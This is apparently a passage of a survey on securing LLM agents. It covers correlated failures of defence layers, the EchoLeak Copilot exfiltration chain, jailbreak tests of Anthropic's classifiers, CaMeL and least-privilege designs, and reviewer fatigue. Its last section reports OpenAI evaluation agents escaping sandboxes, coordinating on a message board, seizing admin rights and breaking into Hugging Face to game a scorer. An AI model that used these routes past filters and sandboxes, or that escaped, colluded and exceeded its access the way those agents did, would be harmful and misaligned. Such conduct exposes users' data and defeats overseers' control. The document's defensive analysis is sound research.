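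### Why language models miss the same attacks

Engineers learned long ago that separate components can share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents running on 23 models, and also found many shared failures.

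LLMs share mistakes on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. A security system can use such disagreements by blocking anything that any layer flags, but it then also raises every layer's false alarms.

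Layers of different kinds should be less likely to fail together. A learned filter classifies text by its apparent meaning, a permission rule checks whether an action is allowed, and a network limit checks where data is going. An attacker may fool the filter by rewording an email, but this doesn't change the address the stolen data must be sent to, so the network limit can still block it.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this idea on checks that an agent's actions must pass before they run. The test set had 560 harmful actions. One layer consisted of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of an action, and four LLMs acted as judges. The results for two typical pairs were:

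| Pair of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one LLM judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang's stricter count treats referring an action to a person as a miss. By that count, any two judges counted as only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers. The rules plus one judge counted as about two. Using judges from different companies did not remove the overlap. Yang could not tell how much of it came from similarities between the models and how much from actions that are hard for anyone to judge.

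A layer's score on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

This is good evidence that different kinds of layer can complement each other, but the test probably overstates how well the rules work. Developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. The test also didn't include attacks adapted to the layers, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

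An LLM layer can even make attacks more likely to succeed. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate simulated control rooms. In one configuration, a full set of guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Such results support putting some layers outside the model, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends. Kim and colleagues' survey also combines model-based and system-level defences.

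### EchoLeak

Different kinds of layer can still fail in one attack, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal some of this material by emailing an employee. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the hostile email along with confidential documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, without a click, and the request carried the data to the attacker.

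Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes four safeguards that the researchers got past:

| Safeguard | Kind of layer | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Learned filter on incoming text | A hostile email looks like an instruction to an AI, but this one read like a request to the employee |
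| Link removal | Fixed rule for the model's output | Outside links and images have a form the rule recognises, but other valid forms existed |
| Content security policy | Network limit in the browser | Approved addresses are safe to contact, but an approved Microsoft service would pass requests on to outside servers |
| Source references | Information for the user | Copilot shows which documents it used, but the email asked its reader not to mention it |

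Each of these four safeguards had a different weakness, and the researchers searched until they had a way past all of them. The layers made this harder. The network limit blocked the first version of the image attack, and the next version worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's website. To make the attack work without any action by the employee, the researchers had to find a different Microsoft service. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that varied layers slow a skilled attacker, but not that they will stop one.

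Copilot also had no layer to keep an outsider's email from influencing what the model did with internal documents. Such a layer could have stopped the attack however the email was worded. Ravia compares Copilot to a confused deputy in conventional software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that the attack would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That rule would also make Copilot less useful, since some of those emails may contain the answer.

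Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Reddy and Gujral worked only from public reports, so it is less certain what the repair changed. They write that Copilot now strips the overlooked forms of link and image from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts. Stripping links closes a known route for data to leave, while restricting external messages addresses the missing boundary.

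*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with a prompt injection in an email, though it needed the user to click a link. The flaw was fixed in July 2024, but closing that route did not prevent the later attack.

### Anthropic's layered classifiers

The best evidence that layers help comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. They trained both on examples that an LLM generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They aimed to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions on a forbidden subject.

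In the main test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype they attacked would have refused about 44% of the requests ordinary users send to Claude.

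The researchers also measured what each layer added, using a sample of the participants' prompts. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, so the two did not miss all the same attacks.

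A more practical version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and running it took 23.7% more computing power.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had more feedback than a real attacker would, because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the defence unchanged all week, whereas a company could repair weaknesses as they appeared.

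Further tests showed that the two classifiers shared a weakness, because the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier only the answer. Attackers could disguise both texts, for instance by using harmless words for dangerous chemicals, so that neither looked dangerous alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that checks the answer together with the request.

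They then reduced the computation the system needed by adding a probe, a small classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity as input. In the final version, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

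| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Added computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

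Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation when it protects Claude Opus 4. This is strong evidence that layers can require little extra computation and rarely bother ordinary users.

The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk jailbreak, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the rate for separate classifiers, the same number of attempts would yield about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the protected model and some of the test questions along the way.

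Results also depend on who attacks. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the paid programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The results for the probe also support Yang's finding about different kinds of layer. On about 7,000 recorded conversations from earlier attacks, the probe's scores overlapped less with the larger classifier's than the two ordinary classifiers' scores overlapped with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers, and used less compute.

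### From harmful requests to injected documents

Anthropic's classifiers deal with harmful requests from users, not instructions hidden in documents. Developers can list dangerous chemistry as forbidden content because it is dangerous whoever asks about it, but an injected instruction may be harmful only because of who wrote it. The EchoLeak email, for example, got past Microsoft's classifier by looking like normal office correspondence.

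The two kinds of attacker also differ in how often they need to succeed. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on the whole set of questions, because someone trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. An attacker who wants a password may need only one answer from one employee's assistant.

The work shows that layers can make attacks much harder with tolerable drawbacks, but its success rates do not apply to prompt injection. Anthropic's browser tests are more relevant. Extra classifiers there stopped the few injections that still worked against Opus 5, but the tests used only a fixed collection of attacks.

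### Measuring shared failures under attack

To settle whether layers of defence add up, researchers would have to measure how often the layers fail together while an attacker adapts to all of them. Yang measured joint failures, but without an adaptive attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed included one but studied jailbreaks on two old open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2.

They put seven safeguards around each model and distinguished three questions that are easy to confuse:

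- When an attacker targets each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- Does the same text get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the complete stack?

A company needs an answer to the last question, and answering the other two does not provide it. An attacker may get one text past the first safeguard and a different text past the second, even though neither text would get past both. In every comparison precise enough to judge, multiplying the results for single safeguards underestimated how many attacks got through the complete stack. It also underestimated false alarms, predicting that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts when it refused 83%.

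Most of the seven safeguards added little protection. On Vicuna, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. A separate classifier reduced this to 3%, another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Against a different attack, which used a thirtieth of the search effort, the same classifier let through 19%. One safeguard, a probe, separated harmful from harmless prompts well in ordinary tests but stopped none of the adapted attacks.

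That last result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool. It shows that low overlap on recorded attacks may not last once an attacker targets the probe. Anthropic's probe might not fail in the same way, because the attack program could check its texts against the probe it was attacking as it searched, which outside users of Claude cannot do.

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent measurement for prompt injection against a current agent protected by a learned filter, a permission rule and a network limit. Researchers would need to attack the complete system with full knowledge of its design, then test each successful text against every layer separately to see which ones it got past. If the joint miss rate stayed close to the product of the separate rates as the attacks improved, builders could justify multiplying them. If it rose towards the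 miss rate of the best single layer, the other layers would add overhead and false alarms but little security.

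## Whether an agent can be given minimal access and stay useful

A permission rule can work without detecting an attack, but under least privilege, whoever writes the rule has to know the task. An email assistant, though, may summarise a newsletter in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, and halfway through the booking it may need a confirmation code that the airline has sent to the inbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there.

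An attacker who fools the model gets all the access the builder gave the assistant, so granting everything it could ever need is risky. But if the builder grants only what the user's first sentence implies, the assistant cannot fetch the code. Researchers and companies have proposed designs that differ mainly in how much security and usefulness they give up.

### Rules based on who wrote the text

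Under a rule that David C quotes from Willison and Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. Applying this rule doesn't require predicting the task. Suppose an email assistant can search the inbox and send mail, and a stranger's message arrives. The stranger has no right to do either, so the assistant loses both tools while the message is in its context. It can still summarise the message for the owner, but it can't answer the stranger's question about a date in an earlier email, because that requires searching the inbox and sending a reply.

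The rule gets stricter as the context fills. If the context holds messages from several people, the assistant should presumably keep only the privileges they all share, which is almost none for a typical inbox. The rule also leaves open how an assistant regains its privileges. The obvious way is to start again with an empty context, but the assistant then loses whatever it has learned.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is looser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

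- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which a spam message could otherwise trick into forwarding the owner's mail:

| Properties kept | What Email-Bot can do | What the owner loses |
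|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read all mail, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |
| A and C | Read strangers' mail and send messages, with no private data in reach | The real inbox |
| B and C | Use the inbox and send freely, but read only mail from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's mail |

An email assistant without access to the real inbox is of little use outside a test. An assistant that can access the inbox and send email (B and C), but reads only messages from trusted senders, depends on those senders staying trustworthy, and a friend can forward a hostile message or lose control of an account. The most practical choice is therefore an assistant that reads messages from anyone and has access to the inbox (A and B), but relies on a person to check its drafts before they are sent.

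An agent can also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then permanently gives up outside communication before it opens internal systems. This suits research tasks better than correspondence, where the agent needs outside communication at the end to send its reply.

Meta doesn't claim that the rule covers everything. A hostile email could still make Email-Bot give its owner a false summary. The rule is useful as a quick check on a design because it doesn't require analyzing the task, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a harmless reply from a harmful one.

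### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text, use private data and send messages in the same task. It does this by choosing the actions before the agent reads any outside text. Willison had earlier suggested dividing the work between two models, one that has tools but never sees outside text and another that reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL adds a program to connect the two models, and an interpreter to run that program.

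Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
entries = read_calendar(today)
text = reading_model("Format this schedule", entries)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

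CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the program. It has not seen the calendar and never will.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the calendar entries in a variable. It labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The reading model turns the entries into a tidy schedule. If someone has hidden an instruction in a meeting invitation, this model may obey it, but all it can do is return text.
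4. The interpreter stores that text with labels carried over from the calendar entries.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy says that John Doe may not read something the text came from, the interpreter blocks the message.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, explains why the fifth step is necessary. Separating the models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker might still corrupt the data that a correctly chosen action uses. The policies are short pieces of code that the interpreter runs at each tool call, because some facts they need, such as the recipient, may not be known earlier.

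The design is the closest thing agents have to a parameterised query. The planner fixes the structure of the program before outside data arrives, so the data can fill in values but can't add a command. This works even if the attacker completely controls the model that reads the data.

### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

A hostile calendar entry cannot make the assistant email someone else, but it can change the schedule that John Doe receives. Labels may show that the text came partly from an outsider, but they don't show whether it is true. The design also treats the user's words as trusted, so if a user pastes in hostile text from a website, it goes straight to the planner.

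An attacker can also influence a plan that contains choices. If the program sends one reply to urgent emails and another to the rest, the sender can affect which reply goes out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. It doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee, because the planner wrote both branches, but it weakens the guarantee for plans with many branches.

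*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches in an adapted version of CaMeL, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for office and travel tasks. About 24 of those 40 branches depended on a model's answer. Writing out more possibilities in advance makes an agent more flexible, but it also lets hostile text affect more decisions.

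The guarantee also covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one that queried a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and an orchestrator that passed work between them. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address too. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats any request as the user's own words, so it added the extra email.

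The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of agents like this has the weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents pass outside data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. CaMeL was designed to remove this same weakness, which returned because one agent's output became another's instructions.

### What the guarantee costs

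CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before it sees that output. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a search result by looking at it, but CaMeL needs the tool's description to specify it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original CaMeL, had to add format descriptions to their test tools, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

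They then ran five models on 112 professional tasks, with an orchestrator dividing each task among specialised agents. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two.

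For security, they used a version of AgentDojo with several agents and 949 attacked tasks for each model. No policies were active, so the test measured only the protection that comes from fixing the plan:

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
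| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents crossed from one agent to another in the way described above.

The last two rows make the value of CaMeL harder to judge. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks unaided, so a company that added CaMeL to either model would see fewer finished tasks and little measurable gain in security. The benefit would be protection against attacks that are not in the test. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the benchmark more than the model, and the adaptive attacks on other defences support that warning.

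*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a larger loss of usefulness. In its tests, CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and let through none of 629 attacks, while SecureClaw completed 59 of the tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain because SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL's released code to fit their test, and developers usually know best how to run their own system. Missing descriptions of tool output could also lower CaMeL's score considerably.

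### Tasks that change on the way

Most AgentDojo tasks can be done with a fixed plan. For instance, paying the bill in a named file always means reading the file and sending the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this, involving shopping, code repositories and daily life. Each also includes at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all such instructions can't finish.

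The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with four defences that limit an agent's actions from outside the model were:

| Defence | How it limits the agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the available tools at the start | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions as the agent works | 25.0% | 1.6% |
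| DRIFT | Plans at the start, but can approve changes | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. This is less surprising given that Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that cannot be completed with a fixed plan, whereas real users also ask for many things that an agent can plan in advance. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, but this is little evidence of its security because an agent that completes no tasks is easy to keep safe.

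DRIFT's results are more informative. With the three stronger models in that comparison, it completed between 56% and 71% as many tasks as the undefended agent and kept attack success rates between 0.8% and 3.1%. So a system can recover a good part of an agent's usefulness by allowing changes to the plan, but it must then approve the right ones. The attacks all followed a standard template, and Li and colleagues consider them weak against the newest models, so attack success rates might be much higher if the attacker knew how DRIFT works.

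Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 55% of the tasks and let through 9.0% of the attacks. In an earlier test, adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time, so the 9.0% figure makes it look like a better compromise than it is. CaMeL's limits on actions don't weaken in that way when an attacker finds better wording.

### Agents with narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

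| Design | What the agent gives up | What an attacker may still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any action off the list, and any response to what an action returns | The choice among listed actions, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes the list of actions first | Changing course after reading | The contents of a message or other data in the plan |
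| Map-reduce: separate models each read one document and return a tightly limited answer | Free-form answers and comparisons between documents at the reading stage | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Two models: the one with tools handles outside text only as named placeholders | Letting the planner read what it is working with | The value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program doesn't foresee | Values, and the choice between branches |
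| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's request before writing the reply | Details of the request that would improve the reply | The first step, such as the wording of a database search |

The choice of design depends on the job. A customer service bot that sends people to the right settings page loses little with an action selector. For the recruiter's CV screening, map-reduce would have a model read each CV separately and return a score, and ordinary code would rank the scores. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV could still raise their own score and get an interview, but couldn't change anyone else's score or make the system send an email.

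The paper works through ten applications in this way, including a booking assistant and a medical chatbot. This is the clearest evidence that least privilege can work in useful products, provided the builder is willing to define the task in advance. The approach is much less useful to someone who wants a single assistant for everything.

### Labels that spread

Ordinary permissions determine whether an agent may open a file, while information flow control tracks what happens to the contents afterwards. The system labels each piece of data with its origin or secrecy, keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, and blocks actions that would send the data somewhere its labels don't allow. Fides, another design for agents, uses separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

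The difficulty is deciding which labels to put on a model's output. Strict tracking, as noted earlier, has to treat the whole context as having influenced it:

```
sources of the output = every source in the context
permitted readers of the output = people allowed to read everything in the context
```

Suppose a system labels an assistant's output according to everything the assistant has read. The assistant has read a stranger's newsletter, a letter about its owner's salary and a message from a client, and its owner asks it to thank the client. The reply is labeled as partly written by the stranger, so a cautious policy won't let it trigger anything important. It is also labeled as containing the salary, which the client isn't allowed to see, so the assistant can't send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this buildup of labels "label explosion". Once the assistant has read enough,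 every output carries every label, and either the system blocks nearly everything or its operators stop enforcing the rules.

CaMeL delays this by keeping each item in its own variable, so a thank-you message that never used the salary letter doesn't get the letter's label. Kim and colleagues list such variables as one way to limit the spread of labels while keeping firm guarantees, but say the method can slow an agent down substantially. It also works only if the planner can avoid mixing the items, which is difficult with a request such as "answer anything urgent in my inbox".

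Researchers might instead estimate how much each source affected an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information passed from the source to the output, removing an input to see whether the agent's action changes, or tracing the influence inside the model. The second method resembles MELON, the detector that runs an agent twice and compares its tool calls. Adaptive attacks beat MELON in most scenarios, so there is reason to doubt that such estimates could replace strict labels against a determined attacker.

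### Controlled exceptions

Older systems that track information allow two kinds of exception. Declassification releases selected parts of secret data. For example, an assistant might tell a colleague that its owner is busy at three o'clock without revealing who the meeting is with. Endorsement lets the system treat untrusted data as trusted for one defined purpose. For example, an assistant could add a delivery date from a stranger's email to the calendar once a program has confirmed that it is only a date.

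These exceptions recover much of the lost usefulness when the data has a narrow form. They are riskier with prose, because somebody has to decide whether a paragraph is safe to release or to follow. A digital signature helps a little, since it could show that instructions for using a service came from the company that runs it. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a genuine document isn't necessarily safe. Each exception therefore needs its own rule or a person's approval, and attackers can concentrate on it.

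### Turning a request into a policy

Monitors and labels both need exact rules, but users instruct agents in ordinary language. A request to "share the notes with the team" doesn't specify which notes to share or who is on the team. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides the translation from request to rule into three problems: defining terms such as "sensitive", checking that the formal rule matches the request, and limiting how far the rule can drift from the request as the task develops. Existing systems usually leave the translation to an LLM and don't verify the result.

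In the AgentDyn results, Tool Filter removed tools at the start that looked irrelevant to the request but turned out to be essential. Progent set permissions less accurately when there were more tools, and its mistakes built up over long tasks until it was blocking almost everything useful. Both systems mostly failed by being too strict, which is safer than being too permissive, but people are likely to switch off a defence that keeps blocking their work.

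Several projects make the translation easier by applying the rules at a better point. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce rather than to the clicks themselves. Each site's developers supply information about what the requests do. CaMeLoT checks a whole plan before running it, using a formal language for describing the order of events. CaMeLoT could presumably establish that an approval always comes before a payment, but someone still has to think of that rule.

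An organisation can also set fixed limits on an agent's access and allow an LLM only to tighten them for each task. A mistake by the LLM would then make the agent less useful or leave it with more access than the task needs, but never with more than the organisation had allowed. This falls short of least privilege, but it limits the harm a mistake can cause.

### Approval from habit

Nearly all these designs refer hard cases to a person. Meta's rule does so when an agent needs all three properties, and systems that track labels can do so when an action would break a rule. Human approval is an old safeguard, but agents can ask for it very often. When Li and colleagues prepared AgentDyn, the agents stopped to ask for confirmation so often that the researchers had to instruct them to finish without asking.

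People who see many harmless requests get used to approving them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may let unsafe actions through, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Reviewers may also lack the information they need to judge a request. An email to a supplier can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the new account number in it came from a stranger's message.

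According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), how well approval works depends on the reviewer's workload, the interface and familiarity with the task, and it can change over time. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is in effect acting alone, whatever the company's policy says. The profile therefore calls for evidence such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends habituation tests, in which the company slips in proposals with serious mistakes, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch.

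Asking for approval less often should also help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes agents that look for plans needing fewer approvals under their information flow policy. For instance, an assistant might finish a reply before opening a stranger's attachment. The paper measures the total number of interruptions on completed tasks, and the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than a chosen number of interruptions. When that number is zero, the second measure is the share of tasks the agent completes entirely within its policy. Both measures assume that the person would approve each request, so they show how much attention an agent requires but not whether that attention would stop an attack.

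Some products are giving part of the person's approval work to a model. Claude Code combines permission rules with a model that assesses proposed actions, and offers an optional sandbox. Meta is researching oversight agents for the approvals that its own rule requires. A model doesn't get tired, but it can be fooled by wording, which is why the agent's actions needed approval.

### What would settle the question

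Builders can already give narrow agents minimal access without losing much. It is still unclear whether a general assistant can have strong security guarantees and complete nearly as many open-ended tasks as an undefended one. CaMeL's losses in task completion seem to shrink as models improve, but that trend comes mostly from tasks an agent can plan in advance. A better planner will anticipate more possibilities, but it still can't predict what an unread email contains.

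A convincing test would use more tasks like AgentDyn's, run them on current models, and compare the results with the same models undefended. The system would have to write its own policies from users' requests, because that is the hardest part, and researchers who write a policy for each test task do it for the system. Attackers would know the design and would try to influence which branch the agent takes and corrupt its data, as well as add actions. The researchers would also count how often users are asked for approval, and plant some bad requests to see whether users reject them.

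Least privilege would carry over to general assistants if a system stayed within a few percentage points of the undefended agent under those conditions and its developers could prove which harmful actions it rules out. If new systems keep losing a large share of the tasks, as DRIFT did with the three stronger models, companies will have to decide for each job whether they need the guarantee or the flexibility.

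## Whether sandboxes hold when the agent itself looks for a way around them

A program, usually a sandbox, has to enforce any limit on an agent's access. Sandbox designers have mostly planned for outsiders trying to get in and for faulty programs. But an agent can also search the sandbox for weaknesses with no attacker involved, because getting out would help it finish its task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such unsanctioned behaviour "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would have forbidden. The sandbox tests on open-source agents described earlier don't cover this danger, because the researchers wrote those attacks in advance.

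### Hostile code and the malicious insider

Security engineers have two older models for a threat that starts inside the system. One is hostile code, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents to. This comparison sets the right standard for the sandbox, which has to withstand deliberate misuse, but it understates what an agent can do. Most malware carries prewritten attacks, whereas an agent can study the system around it and work out new ones. Engineers can also isolate suspected malware completely, while an agent is of little use without tools and software.

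The other model is the malicious insider. Like an employee, an agent holds valid credentials and may use permitted access for a purpose nobody approved. Employers limit the damage by narrowing each person's access, dividing sensitive jobs between people and keeping logs that staff can't edit, and all of these measures apply to agents.

The insider model fits agents less well when it comes to motive. Employers also rely on the fear of dismissal or prosecution, which has no obvious equivalent for an agent. An agent may also have no ill will to detect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Dividing a job between several people protects against insiders because most people won't conspire, but copies of one model with similar tasks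 may cooperate readily.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

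1. In May, agents in training runs left notes for one another on the package service and used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this.
2. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
3. On 4 July the service failed under the agents' heavy use. Staff discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the service, removed a login that many agents had shared, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
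4. On 8 July agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw that nobody had known about. They also set up a new message board on the package service.
5. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They used logins that its users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in its systems, to run code on 41 production workers and copy four private code repositories.
6. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents inside its own research systems.

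OpenAI had two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Those 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

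Much of this began with tasks that seem to have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they got them. In their view, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts the agents wanted a passing score. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

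Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site had no option for this. The agent found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their counts are approximate because they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

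### The safeguards that were off

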